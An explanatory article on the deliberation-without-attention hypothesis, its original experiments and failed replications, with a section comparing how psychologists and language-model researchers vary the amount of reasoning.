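# Deliberation without attention, its failed replications, and the intuition-versus-reasoning framing of language models

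## Background: giving people and language models time to think

Deliberation without attention is the idea that people make complex choices better if, after taking in the facts, they think about something else for a few minutes before choosing. Its best-known support came from *On making the right choice* (2006), a *Science* article by the Dutch psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis and three colleagues. The article reported that conscious thought gave better results for simple purchases such as towels and worse ones for complex purchases such as cars. Larger studies then failed to find an advantage from distraction, including an experiment with 399 students that Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues (2015) described in an article also titled *On making the right choice*.

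Research on language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now uses similar terms. Some researchers call it intuition when a model answers at once and deliberation when it first writes out its steps. If a well-known finding that thinking less improves complex choices did not hold up, the implications for claims that language models do better on "intuition" depend largely on what the experimenters did in each case. Experimenters control thinking only indirectly, through a time limit, a distraction, an instruction or a software setting, and then compare the answers.

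### How psychologists vary thinking

*A Theory of Unconscious Thought* (Dijksterhuis and Nordgren, 2006) describes the design that started the debate. Participants read 48 facts in random order, twelve about each of four imaginary apartments in Amsterdam. One apartment had mostly good features and another mostly bad ones. Some participants rated the apartments immediately, and others had three minutes to think first. The rest expected questions later and spent the three minutes on a two-back task, in which a person watches a stream of items and signals whenever one matches the item two places before it. The task requires constant attention, so these participants could not consciously think about the apartments while doing it.

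The distracted and deliberating participants had the same amount of time but directed their attention differently. Neither the distracted nor the immediate participants thought consciously about the decision, but the distracted ones had three more minutes. To support a theory of unconscious thought, the distracted group would have to do better than both other groups. If it did better than only the deliberators, the simplest explanation would be that distraction had no effect and this kind of deliberation made decisions worse.

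The standard version also uses an unusual kind of deliberation. People have to think from memory, without looking at the facts again, as The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making* points out. They also have to keep going for the full period. Nieuwenstein and colleagues let half of their students stop whenever they were ready, because earlier experiments had suggested that people need only about 30 seconds and may choose worse when they have to deliberate for minutes.

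Psychologists who study reasoning problems rather than consumer choices mostly use other techniques. They set a deadline, make people hold a pattern of dots in memory while answering, or tell them to trust reason or feeling. In the two-response method, the same person answers twice. A typical instruction for the first answer, from *Reasoning about climate change*, is "Just give the first answer that intuitively comes to mind". The problem then appears again, and the person can take as long as they like.

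*How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research* (Isler and Yilmaz, 2022) compared these techniques on 3,667 adults in the UK. Everyone answered five questions, each with a tempting wrong answer. People under no special conditions averaged 2.24 correct answers. The table shows each technique's effect as Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages measured in standard deviations. Psychologists usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

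| What participants had to do | Correct answers, against the control groups | Size (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer within 5 seconds | Fewer | 0.46 |
| Answer within 10 seconds | Fewer | 0.38 |
| Remember a dot pattern (easier, harder) | Fewer | 0.19, 0.23 |
| Rely on emotion | Fewer | 0.53 |
| Rely on reason | No difference | 0.01 |
| Wait at least 10 or 20 seconds | No difference | 0.01, 0.02 |
| Explain each answer in writing | Slightly more | 0.19 |
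| Complete a long training on common biases | More | 0.58 |

Deadlines lowered scores, but forced waiting did not raise them. This affects how to read older experiments, many of which compared a deadline with a delay and had no control group. Here the 5-second and 20-second groups differed clearly (d = 0.48), and nearly all of the difference came from the deadline, but someone who saw only those two groups might well credit the extra time. Writing out an explanation helped a little, though the gain is uncertain. It was statistically significant against only one of the two control groups taken separately, and people who both waited and explained their second answer in the two-response method did no better than the controls.

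Deadlines don't produce pure intuition either. In the 5-second condition, only 30% of answers arrived in time. De Neys and Raoelison (2025), in *Humans and LLMs rate deliberation as superior to intuition*, used a stricter procedure. They first measured how long people took without pressure, about 12 seconds on average, then set the deadline at 6 seconds and, in some studies, added a memory task. Even so, they note that nobody has established how short a deadline or how heavy a memory load must be to rule out deliberation. An "intuitive" answer in this literature is one given with less deliberation than some other answer.

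### How researchers vary thinking in language models

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In each forward pass, it runs the text so far through a stack of layers to produce the next token. The software adds that token to the text and repeats the process. Since the number of layers normally stays the same, each token gets roughly the same depth of computation whether the question is easy or hard. Pausing between passes doesn't help, because the model computes nothing during the pause. The usual way to spend more computation on a question is to have the model write more before it answers. Researchers call this intermediate text a "chain of thought" and the computation used to answer "test-time compute".

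One of the questions that Isler and Yilmaz used shows the difference. A patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and takes 48 days to cover a lake. How long does it take to cover half the lake? The tempting answer is 24 days, but the correct answer is 47. If a model has to reply with only a number, it must do any working within its layers, in the first pass or two after the question. If it can write first, it may produce something like "the patch doubles daily, so it covered half the lake one day before it covered all of it, and 48 minus 1 is 47." Every word of that becomes input to later passes, so when the model gives its final answer, 47 is already in the text and the model only has to copy it.

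This question is famous, so a model might also give 47 at once because the answer appeared in its training text. A fairer test would change the problem, for instance by asking when the patch covered an eighth of the lake (day 45).

People first got language models to write a chain of thought by asking for one in the prompt, whereas reasoning models are trained to write one. Raschka, in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, credits OpenAI's o1, from 2024, with making such models popular. About four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek followed with R1 and published its training recipe. The central step in that recipe is reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The model makes many attempts at each problem, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning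 Models*, review evidence that the improvement comes from the longer text rather than from deeper computation behind each token.

OpenAI tells developers to expect between a few hundred and tens of thousands of reasoning tokens per answer, which users pay for but cannot read. Developers choose an effort level from "none" to "max", though some models support only part of the scale. Older models took a token budget instead. AISI's *Reasoning*, a documentation page for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, equates "low" effort with 4,096 tokens and "high" with 16,000 for Claude models up to version 4.5. Anthropic and Google have since deprecated such budgets in favor of effort levels.

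An effort level does not fix the amount of reasoning, which is a loss for experimenters. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models may produce no reasoning tokens on a prompt that looks easy, even at a high setting. Anthropic's *Adaptive thinking* describes effort as soft guidance and notes that the prompt's ordinary wording also affects how much the model reasons. For example, adding "Answer directly without deliberating" tends to suppress reasoning on that turn.

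Switching reasoning off has become harder too. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra rejects requests that set effort to "none". For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 models, AISI reports that its software accepts "none" but leaves the setting out of the request, so the model reasons anyway. A researcher who trusted the label could unknowingly compare two conditions that both use reasoning and conclude that reasoning makes no difference. Some models, such as Claude Opus 5, still allow reasoning to be turned off. In every case, the safe course is to count the reasoning tokens, which both companies report with each answer, just as a careful psychologist checks how many people met the deadline.

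### System 1 and System 2

Psychologists have long divided thinking into a fast, intuitive type and a slow, deliberate type, in what are called dual-process theories. Keith Stanovich and Richard West introduced the labels System 1 and System 2, and Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) made them popular. People use System 1 to recognize a face or come up with "24" for the lily-pad question with hardly any effort. They use System 2 to check the 24 and find it wrong. Some psychologists prefer the terms Type 1 and Type 2, and newer theories dispute the simple picture in which the slow system corrects the fast one.

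AI researchers use the labels as shorthand. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), for example, uses "System 1" for a model that answers a question directly and "System 2" for one that works step by step. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, instead calls ordinary language models System 2 machines, even when they give a one-line reply, because they produce text token by token. Roitman keeps "System 1" for models that return a decision, such as spam or not spam, in one or a few forward passes.

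People also tend to value reasoning above intuition. In a study by De Neys and Raoelison, people rated imaginary reasoners who were slow and reflective above those who were fast and intuitive, even when the descriptions gave both the same accuracy. ChatGPT 3.5 and 4 produced the same pattern. Reports that people choose better after distraction than after thinking, or that a model does better without its chain of thought, probably get more notice because they contradict this expectation.

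### Four meanings of "intuition"

A snap judgment is the first answer that comes to mind, whether good or bad. Answering "24 days" to the lily pad problem is one example. Another is an impression of a teacher from a ten-second clip, which can be surprisingly accurate. In a study described in The MIT Press Reader, viewers' ratings of 13 college teachers on traits such as confidence correlated at more than 0.70 with the evaluations of students who had spent a whole semester in class with them.

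Skilled recognition is also fast, but it comes from practice. Kahneman wrote in his 2011 book that "intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition," a line quoted in Farnam Street's *Daniel Kahneman and Herbert Simon on Intuition*. Lecture slides from UC Irvine trace the research to a 1973 study that attributed chess experts' strength to a perceptual skill in recognizing complex patterns, and to work on fire commanders in the 1980s. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) concluded that the quality of such a judgment depends on how predictable the environment is and whether the person has had the chance to learn its regularities. Speed alone does not make a judgment reliable. When Malcolm Gladwell, whose book *Blink* made first impressions fashionable, tried to tell from videos which couples' marriages would last, he did no better than chance.

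Dijksterhuis and Nordgren define unconscious thought as thought about a task that goes on while conscious attention is elsewhere. It is slow. In their example, a person who cannot choose between Florida and Tuscany for a holiday puts the question aside and finds a day later that they have settled on Tuscany. A snap judgment leaves no time for such thought, which is why the apartment experiment had a separate group who rated the apartments immediately. Evidence that a few minutes of distraction do not help is therefore not evidence against a chess master's ability to judge a position at a glance, and it is only loosely relevant to first impressions.

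*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) equates intuition in a model with an immediate response or a short chain of thought, and deliberation with a long one. An answer that a model gives without written steps has something in common with each of the human cases. It comes at once, it draws on training that somewhat resembles an expert's practice, and the computation behind it is not visible. But nobody has distracted the model or given it extra minutes. The answer may also contain steps after all, because a one-word answer takes a forward pass or two, while a three-paragraph reply with reasoning switched off takes several hundred, and the model can work through the problem in the reply itself.

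## The claim that distraction improves complex choices

According to unconscious thought theory, people make better complex choices by thinking unconsciously, while their attention is elsewhere, than by thinking consciously. Dijksterhuis (2004), in *Think Different*, reported five early experiments on the idea. Two years later, Dijksterhuis and Nordgren set out the theory as six principles.

The capacity principle starts from how little people can consciously consider at once. Dijksterhuis and Nordgren put the limit at about seven items, or 10 to 60 bits of information per second, against roughly 11.2 million bits for the whole human system. Someone who thinks consciously about four apartments therefore has to base the decision on only a few of the facts. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because vision accounts for about 10 million of those bits, and being able to take in a street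 scene doesn't necessarily mean a brain can weigh up apartments. Dijksterhuis made a similar point in 2004 when he wrote that a very powerful computer might do nothing except sort mail by zip code.

According to the weighting principle, people naturally weigh each attribute roughly by how much it matters to them, but conscious thought disturbs these weights by favoring reasons that are easy to put into words. The main evidence was a 1993 experiment by Timothy Wilson and colleagues, in which people who analyzed their reasons before choosing a poster to take home were less happy with it weeks later than people who chose without analyzing their reasons.

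According to the rule principle, conscious thought is better at following exact rules. Distracting people does not help them work out 13 × 14. A person with a firm rent limit of €600 can consciously reject an apartment at €605 and accept one at €595, but the theory holds that unconscious thought treats the two rents as practically the same.

The other three principles matter less for consumer choices. One is that attention distinguishes conscious from unconscious thought. Another is that conscious thought starts from expectations, while unconscious thought builds up from the facts. The last is that conscious thought is focused, while unconscious thought ranges widely.

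Together, the principles about capacity, weighting and rules predict the deliberation-without-attention effect, in which conscious thought works better for simple choices and unconscious thought works better for complex ones. Dijksterhuis and Nordgren define complexity as the amount of information a choice involves. Conscious thinkers can use their precision when they have four facts about each car, so they should choose better than unconscious thinkers, but with twelve facts they run out of capacity and their choices get worse. Unconscious thought is less precise but has capacity to spare, so its results should stay about the same however many facts there are. Most later research tested only the prediction for complex choices, the "unconscious thought advantage", in which people choose better after distraction than after deliberation.

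### The 2004 experiments

The first experiment was the apartment study with 48 facts and a two-back task. The best apartment had eight good features out of twelve, and the worst had four. In the second experiment, students saw each apartment's features together in a list and then chose one apartment. The third experiment used three possible roommates and distracted people with anagrams for four minutes.

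| Experiment | Measure | Immediate | Deliberation | Distraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apartments, 63 students | Rating of best minus worst (10-point scale) | 0.47 | 0.44 | 1.23 |
| Apartments, 94 students | Chose the best | 36.4% | 47.1% | 59.3% |
| Roommates, 145 students | Rating of best minus worst (9-point scale) | 2.08 | 2.72 | 3.15 |

The distracted students did best in every experiment, but the evidence that they beat the deliberators is weak. In the first experiment, the difference between the two groups fell short of statistical significance. In the second, the percentages work out to 16 of 27 distracted students and 16 of 34 deliberators, a gap that chance alone would produce about one time in three. Only the roommate experiment showed a significant advantage over deliberation, and it came almost entirely from the men, about a quarter of the sample. Women scored 3.06 after distraction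 and 3.00 after deliberation.

Comparing the other groups with the immediate choosers helps to show whether distraction helped or forced deliberation hurt. In the second experiment the immediate choosers managed only 36%, which suggests that both other groups gained from the extra minutes and that the distracted group gained more. Deliberators did not do significantly worse than immediate choosers in any of the three experiments. The popular lesson that thinking hard spoils complex decisions goes beyond these results.

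The theory also doesn't predict how deliberators should compare with immediate choosers. Dijksterhuis points out that people who think consciously may also be thinking unconsciously, so they could benefit from the time even if their conscious thought doesn't help.

### The 2006 studies of cars and real purchases

The *Science* article added simple choices to the design and left out the immediate choosers. In its first study, people read about four fictitious cars, each described by either four or twelve attributes. The best car had 75% good attributes, two had 50% and the worst had 25%. People then spent four minutes either thinking about the cars or solving anagrams, knowing they would have to choose afterwards. Each of the four groups had 18 to 22 members.

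With four attributes per car, the deliberators generally chose well. With twelve, only about a quarter of them picked the best car, compared with more than half of the distracted group, according to *Tough Decision?* (Miller, 2006), a news report in the same issue of *Science*. A quarter is what people would score by guessing. A second study, with 12 to 14 people per group, asked for ratings instead of a choice and found the same crossover.

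David Shanks, a psychologist at University College London, offered a simpler explanation in a letter to *Science*. The distracted people may have made up their minds as soon as they had read the facts and then stuck to their choice. If so, distraction contributed nothing, and the deliberators merely confused themselves. The researchers replied that distracted people had beaten immediate choosers in their earlier experiments (MindBlog's *Complex Choices Better Made Unconsciously?*, 2006, reproduces both letter and reply). That answer was relevant, but it relied on other studies because this one had no immediate-choice group. When Rey, Goldstein and Perruchet (2009) added such a group to a similar design in *Does unconscious thought improve complex decision making?*, it did as well as the distracted group.

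The other two studies in the *Science* article looked at things people had bought. In one, 49 students each picked a recent purchase from a list of 40 products and reported how much they had thought about it beforehand and how satisfied they were. For simple products, students who had thought more were more satisfied (a correlation of 0.57). For complex products they were less satisfied (−0.56), and for products in between there was no relation. These correlations come from groups of 15 to 18 people. With 16 people, a correlation of −0.56 is compatible with a true value from about −0.1 to −0.8.

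For the last study, the researchers questioned shoppers leaving two stores and phoned them a few weeks later. They analyzed 27 customers of IKEA, which mostly sells furniture, and 27 of the Bijenkorf, a department store where people tend to buy simpler things such as clothes and kitchen accessories. They split each group at the median by how much people had thought about their purchases. The IKEA customers who had thought less were more satisfied, while the reverse was true at the Bijenkorf.

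The researchers did not assign how much these shoppers thought about their purchases. The article counts those who reported little conscious thought as unconscious thinkers, though it acknowledges that asking people cannot reveal whether they thought unconsciously. Some shoppers may have thought little because one sofa was obviously right, while others thought for days because they were torn between two mediocre sofas, and ended up with one of them. That would explain the IKEA result without any unconscious thought, though not the opposite result at the Bijenkorf. The article also concedes that the two stores may attract different kinds of customers.

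### Is the option with the most good attributes the best?

In a later version of the task, which Nieuwenstein and colleagues used in their large replication, a student sees 48 screens for 2.5 seconds each. Every screen shows the name and picture of a car and one of its properties, such as good mileage. All twelve properties of one car appear before those of the next. After these two minutes, the student either does a word-search puzzle for three minutes or thinks about the cars with only their names and pictures in view, and then presses a key to select the best one.

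The four cars have 9, 6, 6 and 3 good properties. Only the car with 9 is the correct choice, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time. The students don't know that the number of good properties determines which car is correct. The researchers ask them to form a good impression of each car, which people can do without counting.

Counting is the right method only if every property matters equally. Acker (2008), in *New findings on unconscious versus conscious thought in decision making*, lists the properties for a version of the car task in which the totals are 9, 7, 6 and 4. The "best" car, the Hatsdun, and the runner-up, the Kaiwa, have five good properties in common. The Hatsdun also scores on handling, age, cup holders and sunroof, and the Kaiwa on legroom and gear shifting. If w stands for how much a property matters to a particular buyer, the Kaiwa is the better car whenever

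w(legroom) + w(gears) > w(handling) + w(age) + w(cup holders) + w(sunroof).

A tall driver might give legroom 5 points, gears 3, handling 3, age 2, the sunroof 1 and cup holders 0. The Kaiwa would then win by 8 points to 6, but choosing it would be a mistake under the experiment's scoring.

Such drivers may be uncommon. Acker asked 98 Australian students which two properties mattered most to them. The two cars were equal on most of the top answers, and the Hatsdun had better handling, which was also a popular answer. So counting the properties and weighting them by importance favored the same car for the group as a whole, though not necessarily for each buyer. Random assignment should also spread tall drivers evenly across the conditions, so they would add noise without favoring either condition. But if deliberation led people to follow their own priorities more closely, the scoring would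 penalize them for it, which would bias the results against deliberation.

The scoring problem is more serious when people have to pick one option than when researchers subtract the worst option's rating from the best one's. In the roommate experiment, the best option was good on eight dimensions and the worst was good on only the other four. A student could reasonably prefer the worst only if those four mattered, on average, more than twice as much as the other eight.

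The theorists have answered the objection with data on people's own priorities. In the roommate experiment, students also rated the importance of each dimension. Their preferences matched their priorities best after distraction (a correlation of 0.48), less well when they answered immediately (0.39) and worst after deliberation (0.21), but these correlations did not differ significantly. The 2004 article also reports that students gave the importance ratings after judging the roommates, and treats this as a reason for caution, since someone who already likes the tidy roommate may then decide that tidiness matters. Dijksterhuis and Nordgren's account instead puts the ratings about 45 minutes before the judgments, which would remove the problem but contradicts the original report.

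Bos, Dijksterhuis and van Baaren (2011) tested this more directly in *The benefits of "sleeping on things"*, using cars for which counting the advantages and weighting them by importance favoured different choices. Two "Quality" cars had four important advantages, such as good road-holding, and eight trivial drawbacks, such as no cup holders. Two "Frequency" cars had eight trivial advantages and four important drawbacks. All groups preferred the Quality cars on average, but distracted people preferred them more strongly than immediate choosers in all three experiments, which had 30, 72 and 203 participants.

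The largest of the three experiments included people who did the same distracting task after being told they would face no more questions about the cars. Their preference for the Quality cars averaged 9.7 points, close to the immediate choosers' 9.1, while distracted people who expected to choose later averaged 14.2. If distraction helped only by letting people forget trivia, both distracted groups should have benefited. This is some of the better evidence for goal-directed thought outside awareness, though the difference between the distracted groups was only just significant. Bos and colleagues tested whether distraction improves weighting, but no one in their experiments deliberated, so the results don't show whether conscious thought makes it worse.

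### Is the task unfair to conscious thought?

In his letter, Shanks also argued that the deliberators faced a hopeless memory test. They were given 48 similar statements about cars with names like Hatsdun and Kaiwa, and spending four minutes trying to remember which car had which property could leave them more confused than before. Real buyers look up what they have forgotten, and Shanks expected that close to 100% of people would choose the best car if they could study the properties during those four minutes.

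The researchers replied that deliberation also gave poor results when the facts were presented one option at a time, and even when people had all the information at hand. The first claim refers to the second apartment experiment, in which 47% of deliberators chose correctly. That was above chance and, if anything, better than the immediate choosers' 36%, so "poor" is harsh. The second claim rests on a study by Dijksterhuis and Zeger van Olden in which participants chose posters. Those who spent nine minutes distracted were later happier with their poster than those who spent nine minutes thinking about it. But choosing a poster is a matter of taste, so the result doesn't show that people with a list of twelve properties per car would fail to find the car with the most good properties.

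The two sides disagreed less than their exchange suggests. The researchers attributed the deliberators' difficulty to the "low memory capacity of consciousness", and writing the information down makes up for much of that. Dijksterhuis had already acknowledged in 2004 that conscious thought might do better with the information in view.

Dijksterhuis and Nordgren argue that even a written list can lead people astray. It helps them remember the facts but not weigh them, because it tempts them to reason consciously about the pluses and minuses. Their "best of both worlds" hypothesis suggests that people gather the facts consciously, write them down if they like, and then stop thinking about them until a preference emerges. To test this fairly, experimenters would have to let deliberators keep the list. An experiment that takes it away can still show whether distraction beats an immediate choice,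 but it is a poor basis for advising car buyers, who can keep the brochure.

### Snap judgments and incubation

The theory predicts that snap judgments will be worse than choices made after distraction, although a commentary in *Scientific American* described the 2006 article as very much in the spirit of Gladwell's *Blink*. Dijksterhuis and Nordgren were unsure whether immediate decisions are often good. They suggested that the successes in Gladwell's book came from experts answering simple two-way questions, such as whether a statue was real or fake, and doubted that quick intuition would work as well for choosing among four apartments.

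Distraction's claimed benefit more closely resembles incubation, in which a person gives up on a problem, does something else, and later finds the solution. Psychologists have usually explained incubation without assuming that the mind keeps working on the problem unconsciously. A chess player stuck on a bad line of play may forget it during a break and see the board afresh. Distraction could also help people choose apartments without unconscious thought, for example by weakening the undue influence of the first or last facts they read.

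Dijksterhuis therefore looked for signs that memories become better organized during distraction. In the fifth experiment of the 2004 paper, 69 students read 18 sentences about a man named Jeroen, six each suggesting that he was intelligent, extroverted or left-wing, and then wrote down what they remembered. Random recall would put two sentences about the same trait next to each other about 30% of the time. The figure was 46% for distracted students, 37% for deliberators and 35% for those who recalled the sentences immediately. Active unconscious thought explains this better than mere forgetting does, but the students made no decision about Jeroen, so the result doesn't show that better-organized memories lead to better choices.

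Experiments on incubation also measure whether people solve a puzzle or come up with original ideas, rather than how well they choose, so Acker left them out of a statistical review of studies on choice. Dijksterhuis and Nordgren describe one experiment in which people invented names for new kinds of pasta after seeing five examples that ended in "i". People who deliberated mostly kept to that ending, while distracted people used others more often. Getting away from the examples helps when the task is to think of something new, but someone choosing among four apartments already has all the options and needs to judge which is best.

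## What the replications found

Other laboratories soon repeated the car and apartment experiments, with conflicting results. Of the 55 published experiments counted in *The unconscious thought advantage* (Nieuwenstein and van Rijn, 2012), 25 showed some advantage from distraction, 26 showed no difference and four showed an advantage from deliberation.

This record has two possible explanations. On the "moderator account", the unconscious thought advantage is real but appears only when the task has certain features, called moderators, such as a particular kind of puzzle for the distracted group. On the "reliability account", the advantage does not exist, and the successes were flukes of the kind small experiments often produce.

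### The first failures

Acker gave the car task to 98 Australian students in 2008. They saw each of the 48 facts for five seconds, then rated the cars either immediately, after four minutes of thought, or after four minutes of doing a word search. The gap between ratings of the best and worst cars was largest among the students who deliberated and smallest among those who were distracted, the reverse of what Dijksterhuis had reported. On average, the distracted students rated the second-best car above the best one.

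A year later, Calvillo and Penaloza (2009), in *Are complex decisions better left to the unconscious?*, addressed the objection that the car with the most good properties may not be the best car for everyone. They gave one car every good property that any other car had, plus some more, so it was the best choice whatever a buyer's priorities. Psychologists call such an option dominant. In their first experiment, with 80 students in California, 18 of 20 deliberators and 16 of 20 distracted students picked the dominant car from a complex set. Scores that high left little room for either group to do better than the other.

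The next two experiments were harder. The facts about the four cars came in a jumbled order, for two seconds each in one experiment and all on one screen in the other. Students rated the cars instead of choosing one. A final experiment dropped the dominant option, in case it had made the choice too simple. Each of its 38 students judged one complex set immediately and another after distraction. The table shows the average rating of the best option minus that of the worst, on a 10-point scale.

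| Experiment | Immediate | Deliberation | Distraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, 98 students | 1.97 | 2.58 | 1.24 |
| California, one fact at a time, 60 students | 2.10 | 1.75 | 1.45 |
| California, all facts at once, 60 students | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| California, no dominant option, 38 students | 1.79 | not tested | 0.68 |

Distracted participants did worst every time, but none of the differences was statistically conclusive, and the experiments were too small to settle much by themselves. An experiment's power is its chance of detecting an effect that really exists. Calvillo and Penaloza calculated that theirs had a power of between 12% and 40% if the advantage was as large as in the 2004 experiments, so they would have been more likely to miss a real effect of that size than to find it. Still, the results in all four samples went against the theory's prediction, which is awkward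 for it.

A meta-analysis pools small experiments to make up for some of their weakness. It converts the results into effect sizes on a common scale and averages them, giving more weight to the more precise experiments. The usual scale here is Hedges' g, which is Cohen's d corrected for small samples, and positive values mean that distracted participants did better. Acker combined 17 experiments with 888 participants and found an average of 0.25. If that were the true effect, the average distracted person would do better than about 60% of deliberators. But the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true values compatible with the data, ran from just below zero to about 0.5.

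Only five of the 17 experiments had significant results, all favoring distraction. These five had the largest effects and the smallest samples. A small experiment reaches significance only if the effect in its sample is large, so when significant results are more likely to be published, published effects will tend to be too large. At the time, the only published experiments that met Acker's criteria were six by Dijksterhuis and colleagues, and the contrary evidence came from unpublished data.

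Acker also compared both groups with people who chose immediately. Distraction had an advantage of 0.19 over immediate choice, and deliberation had an advantage of 0.08, but neither was reliable. On this evidence, a few minutes of either activity add little to the impression people have when they finish reading.

### A real effect under special conditions?

The theory's supporters analyzed more data and reached a different conclusion. In 2011 Strick, Dijksterhuis and colleagues pooled a large collection of published and unpublished experiments. They found an average effect of 0.218, with an interval from 0.13 to 0.31 that excluded zero. They also reported that the size of the advantage depended on how researchers ran the task. As Nieuwenstein and colleagues summarize the findings, it was larger when:

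- people had to form a general impression of each option;
- they knew that they would have to judge or choose later;
- the choice was complex;
- pictures accompanied the facts;
- the facts came grouped by option instead of in random order;
- each fact appeared only briefly;
- the period of thought or distraction was short;
- the distracting task was a word-search puzzle, not anagrams or a task like the two-back.

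The theory predicts some of these. Unconscious thought is supposed to serve a goal and to excel at complex choices, so it should help only if people know that a decision is coming and have many facts to weigh.

It is harder to see why a word search should work better than anagrams, as the 2011 analysis suggested. Acker had used a word search and found no advantage for unconscious thought. He then suggested that anagrams might suit it better, because people scan a grid of letters systematically, much as they do when thinking consciously. The more features analysts examine, the more likely they are to find some that appear to matter only by chance, so the list needed a test on new data.

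Nieuwenstein and van Rijn assumed the effect was real and built a task with every feature on the list. Each of 48 students made two choices, one after deliberation and one after distraction, so that differences between people would not be mistaken for an effect of distraction. Thirty students chose the best option after distraction, compared with 25 after deliberation. A gap at least that large would occur by chance more than a quarter of the time (p = .28). The researchers reached the same conclusion when they scored each choice by how much its properties mattered to the student who made it.

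They then looked for something that the successful experiments had in common, and found it in the deliberators' scores. Twenty-six earlier experiments had used choices among four options with twelve properties each. In six of the seven that favored distraction, the deliberators had done no better than guessing. That was true of only one of the other 19. Perhaps distraction helps only when something makes deliberation go badly, so the researchers tried to bring that about in three ways:

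- **Mental fatigue.** Twenty-four students worked on other tasks for 45 minutes first. Ten chose correctly after deliberation and ten after distraction.
- **Repeated decisions.** Thirty-two students made eight choices in a row. Both conditions stayed above 70% correct throughout.
- **Greater complexity.** Twenty-four students chose among five options with 15 properties each. Here the theory predicts that distraction will pull ahead. Instead, 11 students chose correctly after deliberation and only 5 after distraction, though the gap was not quite significant (p = .08).

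Luck could explain the deliberators' low scores in the successful experiments. With 20 people per group, a few poor choosers are enough to lower the deliberators' score to chance level and make distraction look helpful.

### The experiment with 399 students

Nieuwenstein and colleagues then repeated the first of these experiments with about eight times as many people. They tested first-year psychology students at the University of Amsterdam, where Dijksterhuis had run the original experiments, and used his descriptions of cars. Of the 423 students, they excluded 24 who were not native Dutch speakers. Excluding them did not change the results.

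The task again had every feature that the supporters' analysis recommended. Each student chose once among four cars and once among four apartments, making one choice after distraction and the other after deliberation, in an order that varied between students. Only half of the students had to deliberate for the full three minutes. For comparison, the last row of the table shows six earlier experiments by the theory's supporters.

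| Who chose | Correct after deliberation | Correct after distraction |
|---|---|---|
| All 399 students | 58.2% | 61.9% |
| 269 women | 61.7% | 65.1% |
| 130 men | 50.8% | 55.4% |
| First choices only (196 and 203 students) | 55.6% | 55.2% |
| Six earlier experiments (172 and 150 people) | 31% | 62% |

The 3.7-percentage-point difference between the two conditions was not significant (p = .30), and it disappeared among the first choices. The distracted students did as well as the distracted people in the supporters' experiments. The deliberators did better than their counterparts in those experiments, with 58% correct compared with 31%.

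The larger sample also resolved a conflict between earlier findings on gender. In 2004, mainly men benefited from distraction. In the 2012 experiments, men did better after deliberation, while women did slightly better after distraction. In the larger sample, distraction made about the same small difference for men and women.

A result that is not significant may mean that there is no effect, or only that the data are too sparse to show one. To separate these possibilities, the researchers calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. They compared the hypothesis that distraction gives no advantage with the hypothesis that it gives an advantage like the one in the six earlier experiments. Using only first choices, to match those experiments, they found a Bayes factor of 7.83 in favor of no advantage. Someone who thought the two hypotheses equally likely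 beforehand should now be about 89% confident that distraction gives no advantage.

The Bayes factor depends on the rival hypothesis, which here was the large advantage implied by the six experiments. The researchers note that it would be lower against a smaller advantage. From a baseline of 58% correct, the supporters' own average effect size of 0.218 would mean eight or nine more correct choices in every hundred. The observed gain was 3.7 points, with a margin of error of roughly seven points either way, so it is compatible with an effect of that size and also with a slight advantage for deliberation.

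The researchers estimated that they had a 99.7% chance of detecting an effect of 0.218. This looks too high, because they seem to have treated a difference between separate groups as if it were a difference within the same people. The experiment is strong evidence against an advantage anywhere near as large as the gap between 31% and 62%, but it doesn't rule out a small one.

### Sixty-one published effects

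To see whether other experiments supported even a small advantage for distraction, Nieuwenstein and colleagues searched for every published experiment comparing distraction with deliberation on a complex choice among described options. Including their own, they had 61 effects. Forty-five were not significant, 12 significantly favored distraction and 4 significantly favored deliberation. If there were no true effect and researchers published everything, chance alone should produce about three significant results, split roughly evenly. There were 16, mostly favoring distraction, so either distraction sometimes helps or results favoring it were more likely to be published.

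The average effect was 0.15, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.26, which at face value is a small but real advantage. To check whether selective publication had inflated it, the researchers drew a funnel plot, a graph of each experiment's effect against its precision. Large experiments should cluster near the true effect at the top, while small ones should scatter widely to both sides at the bottom, forming an upside-down funnel. If one of the bottom corners is nearly empty, results of that kind may have gone unpublished. Many small experiments in this plot showed big advantages for distraction, but few showed equally big advantages for deliberation. The asymmetry was statistically significant (p = .04).

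The trim-and-fill procedure estimates what the average would be if the funnel were symmetrical. It sets aside the most extreme small experiments on the crowded side and finds the center of the rest. Then it puts the extreme ones back and adds an invented mirror image of each on the sparse side. Here it added ten, and the average fell from 0.15 to 0.018, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.14.

The 0.018 estimate relies on ten experiments that trim-and-fill added and that may never have taken place, so it should not be treated as a measurement. Small experiments can also show larger effects for legitimate reasons, for instance if they follow the original procedure more closely. Other statisticians have shown that trim-and-fill works poorly when journals screen out nonsignificant results. The researchers reply that such screening cannot have been strict here, because most of the published results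 were nonsignificant, and that all the experiments used much the same task.

Even without the correction, the plot shows that the significant advantages for distraction came from the less precise experiments, while the more precise ones found either no difference or an advantage for deliberation.

Results in favor of deliberation could have gone unpublished because a finding that thinking helps is unsurprising, and because reviewers can easily dismiss a small experiment that contradicts a famous one. Researchers who believe in deliberation without attention may also try several measures or several versions of a task until one shows the effect.

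*Unconscious Thought Theory in Decline* (Replication Index, 2022), a broader check, also found evidence of selective reporting. It covers 534 test results that a program collected from 44 articles on unconscious thought. Of these, 64% were significant, but the estimated average power was only 30%, with an interval from 10% to 50%. Tests with 30% power should be significant about 30% of the time, so researchers had probably reported successes more readily than failures.

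The estimate cannot show which findings are false. Of the results, 184 met a much stricter standard of significance, and most of those probably reflect real effects. But the program could not distinguish tests of the theory from incidental tests, so nobody knows how many of the 184 support unconscious thought.
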